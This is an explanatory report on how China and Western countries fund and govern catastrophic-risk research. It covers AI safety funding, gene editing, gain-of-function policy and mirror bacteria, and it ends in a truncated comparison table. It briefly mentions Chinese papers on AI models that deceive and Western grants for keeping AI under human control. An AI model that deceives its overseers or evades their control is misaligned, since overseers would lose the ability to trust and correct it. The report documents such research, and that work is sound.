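In July 2026 Tsinghua University opened the 清智人工智能安全枢纽 (roughly, the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub), which borrows openly from the West. The university announced on its Chinese news page on 21 July that it had held a launch ceremony and an international academic symposium. Labenz, who attended the launch and could find no English-language coverage of it, says that the hub belongs to the university's College of AI, which Yao heads. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. The hub plans to host visiting foreign researchers and to pay for its own students to visit similar centres abroad.

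The organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz thought it was philanthropic but did not learn who gave it. If the donors are Chinese, rich people in China may be more willing to support unusual research than his general account suggests. But the gift may still have been fairly conventional, because few recipients are more respectable than Tsinghua, even if the subject is new.

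### Whether effective altruism suits China

Some people who want China to do more about AI risk think effective altruism, the movement that brought many Western researchers into the field, is a poor fit for the country. They would rather fund technical research on alignment. Research gives people a professional reason to work together, and over several years the community that forms may change the opinions of China's elite and eventually its policy.

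The movement's methods seem hard to use in China. In the West it grew through independent charities, student groups and a few very rich donors, and it encouraged people to choose their own causes. In China, a group that sets its own priorities for humanity and recruits students to pursue them could easily look like political activism. The movement's foreign origins may also be a handicap. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down, though nobody he met told him they believed this.

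The counterargument is that much of what the movement supported has already taken hold in China. Chinese scientists signed the statement on extinction, and they have published papers on deception and on the difference between how a model behaves and what it has learned internally. The Tsinghua hub follows Western examples, and Concordia, a small group outside the universities, has survived. People can accept the idea of reducing the largest risks first without adopting an American lifestyle or vocabulary.

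These examples are better evidence of AI safety research than of effective altruism, since a researcher can do such work without sharing the movement's philosophy. The pessimists seem too gloomy about whether Chinese researchers will study catastrophic risk, but so far they have the better case for doubting that a movement of donors and volunteers will form around it.

The two sides also expect different people to persuade China's leaders. If the movement suits China badly, eminent insiders such as Yao, Xue and Fu, whose authority does not depend on it, will do the persuading, and foreign supporters would do best to work with their laboratories. If the movement can take root, younger researchers and independent groups are likely to put more new ideas on the official agenda themselves over time.

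The available evidence favours the insiders. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI that called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect the group's influence. The timing is suggestive, but the Third Plenum had listed AI among public safety problems nine months earlier, and officials could have taken the language of warnings and emergencies from their epidemic plans. Zhou Bowen is a more direct link because he helps lead CnAISDA and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

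Influence of this kind would not mean that independent groups had failed. Concordia helped write the risk framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs. An idea could therefore start with a small group in Beijing and reach a national standard under a well-known scientist's name. Comparing successive drafts of the standards with earlier papers by Concordia and the universities would show how often that happens.

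## Who pays for research on catastrophic risk

In the West, a few rich donors pay for much of the independent research on AI catastrophe, and governments, led by Britain's, pay for a growing share. In China, nearly all the money comes through universities and state laboratories. Nick Corvino estimates in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* that Western philanthropists give very roughly $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. He says independent safety work in China has "basically no money".

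The amounts in the table cannot be added to give regional totals, because some cover one year and others several. The Chinese figures come from *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They cover all AI research, because there is no comparable figure for safety alone.

| Region | Funder | Year | Amount | What the money buys |
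|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | About $40 million planned for one call | Technical research on AI safety |
| United States | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $34 million | Grants to non-profits, mostly for work on AI |
| United States | National Science Foundation | 2023 | $10.9 million | University research on safe machine learning |
| United States | CAISSI | 2026 | Up to $10 million | Model tests, guidance and standards |
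| Britain | AI Security Institute | Each year | About £66 million | Staff, model tests and grants |
| Britain | ARIA | From 2024 | £59 million over several years | Research on mathematical guarantees for AI |
| Britain and partners | Alignment Project | 2025–2026 | £27 million | Outside research on alignment |
| EU | European Commission | 2025 | About €9 million | Contractors to build safety tests for the AI Office |
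| China | National Natural Science Foundation | 2018 | $32 million | AI research of all kinds |
| China | National Key R&D Programs | 2018 | $24 million | AI research of all kinds |
| China | Science and technology megaprojects | 2018 | $82 million | AI research of all kinds |

### American donors and the collapse of FTX

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several advisers judge its applicants separately, and a computer program combines their preferences.

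The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed how quickly such a donor can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some groups lost money they had counted on for salaries. Others had already received their grants and had to deal with bankruptcy administrators who wanted the money back.

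Having several donors protects a research group only if their wealth does not depend on the same thing. Corvino predicts that Western giving to AI safety will pass $1 billion in 2027, after Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and make many of their employees rich. If a non-profit had ten such donors, all with most of their wealth in one AI company, they might all cut their donations at once if the company's share price fell by 60%. The non-profit would also know that it could make its donors poorer by reporting that the company's newest model is dangerous.

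AI companies also spend money on safety, mostly on their own staff, but they do not publish comparable budgets. Their contributions to outside research have been small by the industry's standards. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in announcing a fund of just over $10 million. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger, but it covers many other causes.

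American researchers still depend partly on private donors, despite federal programmes. The National Science Foundation ran its programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so a university group with a federal grant from this programme could have been partly funded by Moskovitz and Tuna. The armed forces also pay for research on making AI reliable, but most of it is about whether a system works in the field and only partly concerns catastrophe.

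### Public money in Britain and the EU

Besides the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds work on ways to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits. Researchers would first build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and state which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI would then have to supply a proof, which a simpler program could check, that its plan was very unlikely to cause any of them. Such a proof covers only the dangers included in the model, so the method would work better for an electricity grid than for a chatbot used by millions of people.

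The European Commission's €9 million pays for contracted services rather than a research grant. Contractors must help the AI Office assess risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and deliver the tests that officials specified. The EU's main research programmes spend far more on AI, but usually under headings such as trustworthy AI, which also cover privacy and fairness. A total for catastrophic risk would depend on how someone classified hundreds of projects.

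### The Alignment Project

AISI leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI follow human intent and stay under human control. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In early 2026, AISI announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

AISI gives no total for the first 60 awards, so the average grant cannot be calculated. The £27 million is the total available to the programme, which planned to open another round of applications in summer 2026, so dividing it by 60 to get £450,000 per project would overstate the average. Some of the support may also not be cash. When the project began, Amazon Web Services offered researchers up to £5 million in credits for its computers, which can be used to train models but not to pay assistants.

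The backers are unusually varied and include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the additional £12 million. The total therefore includes foreign as well as British money. Much of it also leaves Britain, since the three projects AISI describes in detail involve researchers at Yale, MIT, Stanford and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Canada.

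More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Fewer than one in 13 of the original applicants received a grant. This suggests money limits the amount of research, although some rejected proposals were no doubt weak or had little to do with alignment.

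Companies that pay into a shared fund have less control over individual grants than if they chose the recipients themselves. One of the grants went to LawZero's "Scientist AI", which its developers train to have as little agency as possible, so that it explains and checks claims instead of pursuing its own goals. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that act for their users, and have therefore helped pay for an alternative to their own products. This is some evidence against the suspicion that company donors steer research towards their own methods, but it does not show that they would support a project that could seriously hurt their business, such as work on how governments could enforce a halt to AI development.

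### State money in China

Concordia AI's 2023 report found that China had not yet made a major state investment in AI safety research, either through the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) or through government plans and pilot projects. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports this finding and mentions a possible exception, a new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI, announced in December 2023. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, is broad and also covers security, so some of the grants may have gone to content control.

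Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies how AI models work internally, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not find enough funding, particularly from industry. He said many researchers worked on safety in their own time. Several prominent scientists in China and abroad have called for a fixed share of AI research budgets to go to safety.

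The NSFC is so large that a few safety grants would make little difference to its overall direction. It was due to fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026), so even 70 projects on catastrophic risk from AI would be only about one in 1,000. One of its recent calls was mainly about using AI for scientific discovery in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Rebecca Arcesati, describes the individual grants as fairly modest.

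The state also has a national megaproject for AI, and its rules favour established institutions. In June 2026 the megaproject's office invited applications from universities, research institutes and companies registered in mainland China before 30 May 2025, and from approved bodies in Hong Kong and Macau. Applicants had to choose a topic from the office's list, promise to meet every target for that topic, and get a recommendation from an approved body, such as a ministry or a provincial science department. A professor at Tsinghua could meet these requirements without much difficulty, but a new group of young researchers with an unusual idea about AI risk would probably not qualify.

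City and provincial governments have been more willing to mention safety. By early 2024, Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu and the province of Guangdong had adopted measures to promote AGI or large models, and some called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions. But Concordia AI found that policies in the three largest AI hubs were mainly meant to speed up development. Shanghai and Beijing both set up laboratories for AI safety and governance in 2024. By the end of that year, Concordia AI had seen no further news of the Shanghai laboratory, so an announcement is weak evidence that a city is spending much.

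State laboratories probably provide the most money, but their safety spending is hard to separate from the rest of their budgets. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and also builds its own family of models, as does the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The same engineer might test a model for dangerous abilities and improve its reasoning, so anyone counting safety spending would have to decide how much of that engineer's salary, and of the computers both tasks use, to include.

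Chinese companies pay for safety partly because regulators require it. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes specialist firms that sell safety testing and vendors that guide developers through the government's filing process, which more than 6,000 companies have completed. This market gives engineers paid work on safety, but customers mostly want help passing the official review, which is largely about content. Large developers are also adding their own safety staff. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had created a safety department.

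Chinese research has grown despite the shortage of money. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Of the 28 leading research groups it identified, 20 were at universities. Corvino is therefore probably right about independent organisations, but his description does not fit the field as a whole. Professors can do safety research with students and computers that the university already pays for, and this work will not appear in funding records.

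### Why Chinese and American budgets are hard to compare

In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and some American commentators compared it with US federal spending on AI research. Colvin and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US government, explain that the comparison was misleading. The American figure covered one year of research spending by federal agencies. Tianjin's figure did not appear to be annual or limited to research, it did not come from the central government, and nobody had shown that the money would be spent.

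Colvin and colleagues then looked for Chinese spending comparable to the American figures. The money had to come from the central government, be for AI and for research, and be likely to reach the recipients. They found $138 million for 2018, excluding defence. Only the $32 million from the NSFC fully met these conditions, and the other $106 million met them in part. They left out government guiding funds, which invest public and private money in companies and may have put as much as $6 billion into AI that year.

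The result also depends on what counts as AI. CSET had looked at the same kinds of programme and estimated between $211 million and $452 million. It included self-described AI projects, whereas Colvin and colleagues used the definition that American agencies apply to their own budgets. Under that definition, a project on robots might count as robotics even if much of the work was on AI.

The US government estimated $654 million for its own AI research in fiscal year 2020, almost five times the $138 million for China, but the two figures are not directly comparable. They cover different years, and the Chinese figure is a minimum, based mainly on programmes that provided about a tenth of China's public spending on non-defence research. Colvin and colleagues conclude that no credible national total is possible. The same sum also pays for more of a researcher's time in China than in the United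 States.

These figures predate the boom in large language models, but the problems they illustrate are worse for spending on safety. An analyst would have to decide which AI projects were about safety, and then which of those were about catastrophe. A grant for detecting attacks on image classifiers might count as safety in a Chinese budget, security in a British one and ordinary computer science in an American one. Any claim that China spends a certain fraction of what the United States spends on catastrophic risk is therefore suspect, whichever country it favours.

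### Legal barriers to grants across borders

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which the police oversee, took effect on 1 January 2017. EconoTimes explains that a foreign non-profit can work lawfully in mainland China if it registers a representative office, or if it finds an approved Chinese partner and reports a temporary activity to the authorities. Money for a temporary activity must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate records of it. An organisation that does neither may not run activities in mainland China or pay others to run them on its behalf.

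The law seems to have changed Chinese civil society a great deal. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits went from 80–90% foreign funding to 80–90% domestic funding. The law may not be the only cause, because Chinese donors were also becoming richer and some foreign foundations might have left a wealthier country anyway.

Chinese donors have not filled the gap in funding for AI safety. Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies in the United States gave only two or three times as much as companies in China, but individuals gave roughly 80 times as much. Individual giving matters because Western AI safety grew through gifts from rich people. China has 539 billionaires, according to the Forbes count that ChinaTalk uses, so one or two enthusiasts could pay for a sizeable field. But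 the Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and wealthy donors mostly prefer education, which officials already approve of.

American rules also create obstacles. The Entity List, which includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, does not itself forbid gifts of money, but a grant that came with advanced chips or controlled software could need a licence. American private foundations must do extra checks before they give to foreign organisations, and researchers with federal grants risk losing them if they join certain Chinese recruitment programmes. A cautious lawyer may advise against a small, legal grant to a Chinese laboratory because the legal work could cost more than the grant.

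### Whether Western donors should pay for Chinese safety research

Supporters of Western funding point out that an AI catastrophe might not stay in one country. If a Chinese model helped someone release a dangerous virus, Americans and Europeans could die even if every Western developer had been careful. Supporters also think a little money would fund a lot of research. A researcher like Fu Jie, who has the skills and interest but cannot get a grant, could do two or three times as much safety work if someone paid for the rest of his time. Researchers who gain experience this way might also later advise Chinese officials.

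The United States has paid to make a rival's technology safer before. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991, it spent billions of dollars helping Russia and other former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But Russia was nearly bankrupt and asked for help, whereas China has plenty of money. If China's leaders decided that AI safety was urgent, they could spend more on it in a month than Western donors could legally send in a decade.

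The most serious objection to foreign grants is the political danger to the recipients. People who see AI safety as a Western scheme could cite the grants as evidence. A professor who took the money might lose the trust of the officials the donor hoped to reach. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing would be unlikely to permit large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

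Opponents in the West worry more that the research would improve Chinese AI. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful to a company or an army. This is a good reason not to pay for some kinds of alignment research, but it applies much less to tests of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. Western laboratories also publish many of their alignment methods, so Chinese developers can often use them without a grant.

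The case for small, open grants that avoid these problems is fairly strong. Donors could pay for Chinese students to spend a few months at a Western research group, for joint workshops in Singapore, or for safety tests that anyone can download. A large grant to a Chinese laboratory that also builds frontier models would be harder to justify. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a background in China and was likely to fund more work on the United States, China and AI. This work could include dialogues and policy research in the West, and need not involve sending money to China.

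### How far funders determine what researchers study

Chinese researchers on state salaries and American researchers on private grants often study the same risks. University scientists read each other's papers and want to work on problems that colleagues abroad find interesting, whoever pays them. On technical questions, the source of funding therefore seems to matter less than critics of both systems suppose.

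Funders influence which kinds of organisation exist and how much of each kind of work gets done. Private grants let a young American spend years on an idea that neither the US government nor any AI company considers important, whereas a Chinese researcher usually needs a superior who approves of the subject. Research on what governments should do is more sensitive than research on how models behave, so a Chinese state employer probably restricts it more. American companies may discourage work on different subjects, such as the case for limiting their own size.

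Such influence is hard to prove from a list of grants, because funders also look for people who already share their interests. The Alignment Project offers an unusual chance to separate the two effects, because 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist did not receive money. If those applicants are still studying alignment two years later, the grants mainly rewarded people who would have done the work anyway. The grants will have influenced what people study if most of the unfunded applicants have moved to other subjects while the winners have not.

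The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, which in some years had provided around half of all foundation money for work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding such work. It made its last grants by 2023. An outside evaluation had concluded that the foundation was unlikely to reach its main goal, which concerned the materials used to make nuclear weapons. While the remaining grants were running out, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Think tanks had to look for new donors or cut staff just as governments wanted more advice.

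Governments still spend billions of dollars a year securing nuclear materials and monitoring other countries' weapons, so MacArthur's exit mostly harmed independent analysis. In biology, too, governments pay for vaccines and stockpiles, mainly against known diseases and older weapons such as anthrax, while private donors have supported much of the work on engineered pandemics that could kill far more people. Coefficient Giving is also the largest of these donors. The FTX Future Fund supported such work as well, so its collapse hurt research on both pandemics and AI.

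## Gene editing, dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria

Biologists have dealt with catastrophic risk for longer than AI researchers, and some of the national patterns found in AI also appear in biology. Chinese scientists share many of their Western colleagues' worries, and the US government would rather attach conditions to its own grants than pass general laws. China tightened its rules on gene editing only after a scandal, but scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had created them.

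### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. The team had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. The girls therefore gained little from the editing, and it risked causing unintended mutations that their own children could inherit. The experiment endangered only a few families, but it showed that one ambitious researcher could break a rule that most of his colleagues around the world considered settled.

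More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly signed an open letter that called the experiment crazy and a blow to the reputation of Chinese science. Days later, the organisers of an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong called it irresponsible. The American biologist David Baltimore, who chaired the meeting, described the affair as a failure of self-regulation by scientists. The failure extended to the United States, since an American professor had worked with He Jiankui's team and several others in the country had known of the plans without publicly raising concerns. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including China, called in *Nature* for a temporary worldwide moratorium on gene-edited babies. A commission of American and British academies instead proposed strict conditions for any first use.

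Most European countries already prohibited heritable gene editing by law, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it. In China, ministry guidelines from 2003 forbade the procedure but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court therefore convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Provincial investigators had found that he forged his ethics approval.

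China then changed its laws quickly. The new Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Two months later an amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

The government also set up a national committee on the ethics of science and technology. Since December 2023, institutions that do ethically sensitive research have needed their own review committees, and outside experts must check those committees' decisions on seven kinds of work. These include editing the genes of human embryos in basic research, creating new species that could seriously affect health or the environment, and building some highly autonomous decision-making systems. A genetics scandal thus helped to produce a review system that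 also covers AI. The system's weak point is that it relies on each institution's own committee to recognize that a project belongs on the list.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that much of it is harmless. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses to watch and so help prevent a pandemic, while critics feared that an accident could start one.

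American policy has since changed direction several times. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. In October 2014 the federal government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, which President Trump ordered officials to replace in May 2025. By September his deadlines had passed with no new policy, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, still seemed to be paying for risky virology, according to Reason (2025).

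The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, bans federal money for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director calls this the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent panel will review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Researchers who find that an experiment may fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

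Whether the ban covers an experiment depends largely on how officials judge harm to society. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test a vaccine. This changes which animals the virus can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes, but it would break the ban only if the adapted virus could do serious damage outside the laboratory. A footnote allows reviewers to weigh medical benefits, but the policy prohibits funding for anything that meets the definition.

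The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virology, welcomes the ban on experiments like Fouchier's. He also welcomes the extra review of borderline cases, because no list could anticipate everything researchers might try.

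The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. Institutions without federal funding need only consider similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban would require legislation. The policy also still permits designing a pathogen purely on a computer in most cases. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI in biology but have not banned its use in hazardous projects. The system was also incomplete when the policy was released. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write their guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review panel are in place.

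European countries have no comparable ban, but their general laws on laboratory safety and genetically modified microbes apply to private laboratories as well as public ones. Governments have also improvised, as in 2012, when the Dutch authorities made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published his ferret experiments in an American journal.

China's rules also apply regardless of who funds the research. China adopted national regulations on pathogen laboratories in November 2004, months after SARS escaped from a Beijing institute, infecting nine people and killing one. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research into three levels of risk and requires approval or registration for the upper two. Outsiders can read these laws, but finding out how strictly inspectors enforce them is much harder.

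### COVID-19 and the loss of trust

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made all of this harder to discuss between countries. American grants had supported research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory there. Others think the evidence points to infected animals. In May 2021, 18 scientists, including Lipsitch and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable and needed a proper investigation.

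That investigation never fully happened. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that China had not shared much of the information the group had requested. In April 2025, the Chinese government had suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. The US government had barred the Wuhan institute from receiving federal funding for ten years.

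The 2026 policy goes much further and forbids federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", however safe the experiment is. Trump's 2025 order names China as an example of such a country. An American team could not use a federal grant for a joint experiment in Tianjin, even one meant to make laboratories safer. The rule may prevent another controversy like the one over Wuhan, but it also removes a reason for Chinese and American biologists to know each other's work.

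### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA is made of right-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 about the danger of making one (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

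Immune systems depend heavily on the shapes of molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or fight it off. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, and most existing antibiotics might not work. A mirror bacterium would find less food than an ordinary one, but some nutrients have no handedness and could sustain it. Relman, who signed the warning, compares the effect to having a severe immune deficiency against one organism. Children born with comparable defects die young even with antibiotics, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

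Much of the warning about mirror bacteria is extrapolation. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports one scientist's complaint that the warning paid too little attention to how immune systems might respond and to the many drugs available. According to Tom Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence about immunity is weaker. Without creating a living mirror organism, researchers could test whether immune systems detect mirror molecules, but they could not confirm the worst predictions, such as uncontrolled spread through ecosystems.

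The case for restraint holds even if the chance of catastrophe is small, because little would be lost by not creating mirror bacteria. In JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the scientists say they can think of no beneficial use for such bacteria and no containment method that would offset the risks.

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and three scientists at Chinese institutions: Chenli Liu in Shenzhen, Weiwen Zhang in Tianjin and Xinguang Zhu in Shanghai. Relman and the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov had both signed the 2021 letter on COVID-19, but they joined Chinese colleagues in this warning despite that quarrel. Several signatories had once hoped to create mirror organisms. As late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related research.

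In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Since then a team at the University of Minnesota has assembled SpudCell, a synthetic cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) suggests that mirror life could arrive sooner than expected, although SpudCell is neither a mirror cell nor fully alive.

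### Where to stop

The best-known Chinese laboratory in the field belongs to Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, who did not sign the warning. In 2023 Zhu aimed to assemble mirror molecules into cell-like entities that could replicate and metabolise, according to *Mirror-Image Life* (Ball, 2023). His *Nature* commentary *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) called for more dialogue between people with different views. He wanted to keep research on mirror molecules separate from "hypothetical scenarios in the distant future" (quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*).

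Futurism's portrayal of Zhu as arguing that the risks are exaggerated is incomplete. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) quotes his concern that mirror molecules themselves could be toxic or become pollutants. He also agrees with the signatories that work on useful molecules should continue. Such molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

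The main disagreement is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in cells. Zhu is trying to make one, which could greatly speed up the production of mirror proteins but would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Kate Adamala, a Minnesota biologist and the warning's first author, sees no benefit in mirror biology that ordinary biology could not provide. Zhu has a professional interest in letting research go further before it is restricted, though he also knows better than most how hard the remaining steps are.

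Participants in meetings since the warning have agreed that mirror organisms should not be created, but they have not agreed about mirror ribosomes. After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as Think Global Health reports. At the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, scientists called for international action to prevent it, according to Euro2day's *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη*. Participants in Manchester in September debated the limits of research. The Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting in Washington the next month that focused more on how governance could keep pace with the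 science.

The clearest statement came from a US–China Track 2 dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, issued by a Chinese arms-control association (CACDA) and an American non-profit (NTI), says that mirror organisms "should never be created". This is stronger than the Asilomar text, which leaves room for new evidence. CACDA and NTI also want compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and jointly developed standards for research that could be misused, but as private bodies they cannot impose either.

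UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary moratorium, and in March 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General proposed a global forum to develop rules. In July the new American policy made mirror organisms ineligible for federal funding, in a six-word footnote. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting in late September. Some of the hosts later acknowledged in a Straits Times article, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, that scientists still disagree about where research should stop. They suggested increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism, which is probably easier to agree on than a single stopping point.

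### The Tianjin guidelines and the 2025 white paper

Weiwen Zhang had also helped to write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists. It was based on a code that China had proposed to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2015. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed it further with scientists from about 20 countries. They finished in July 2021, at the height of the dispute over COVID-19.

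Under the ten guidelines, scientists should consider how others could misuse their work, manage risks throughout a project and take care over what they publish. Institutions should train staff and supervise research. The code is voluntary and prohibits no particular experiment, so a team could follow all of it and still build a mirror ribosome. Its main achievement was to show that Chinese and American institutions could agree on a text about misuse while their governments were trading accusations.

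The Chinese government now presents the code as its contribution to the world. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper the State Council Information Office published in November, credits Chinese scientists and "their international peers" without mentioning Johns Hopkins. It also repeats China's call for a legally binding system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

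The white paper's section on chemical weapons describes concerns about AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". Its biosecurity section warns that people could misuse new biotechnologies but mentions neither AI nor mirror life. Concordia AI suggests that officials may have mentioned AI only in connection with chemistry to publicise a workshop China had hosted with the global chemical weapons watchdog, since other Chinese government bodies have discussed AI and biology. Chinese scholars have also discussed AI and biology. Xiao Xi of Jilin University has warned that AI models stripped of their safeguards could make it easier for terrorists to obtain or rebuild dangerous biological materials.

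John Gittings of SOAS in London goes further in *Existential Risk: China ticks two boxes out of four* (2025), arguing that China takes climate change and AI seriously but not pandemics or nuclear war. He found few articles on global crises of any kind in six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals from 2024. He is persuasive about the journals, but they are a poor guide to how China treats biological risk, since it has passed a major law on the subject and its scientists have signed an international warning.

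### Which patterns recur

| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | A crime since 2021 | Congress blocks trials | Most countries ban them by law |
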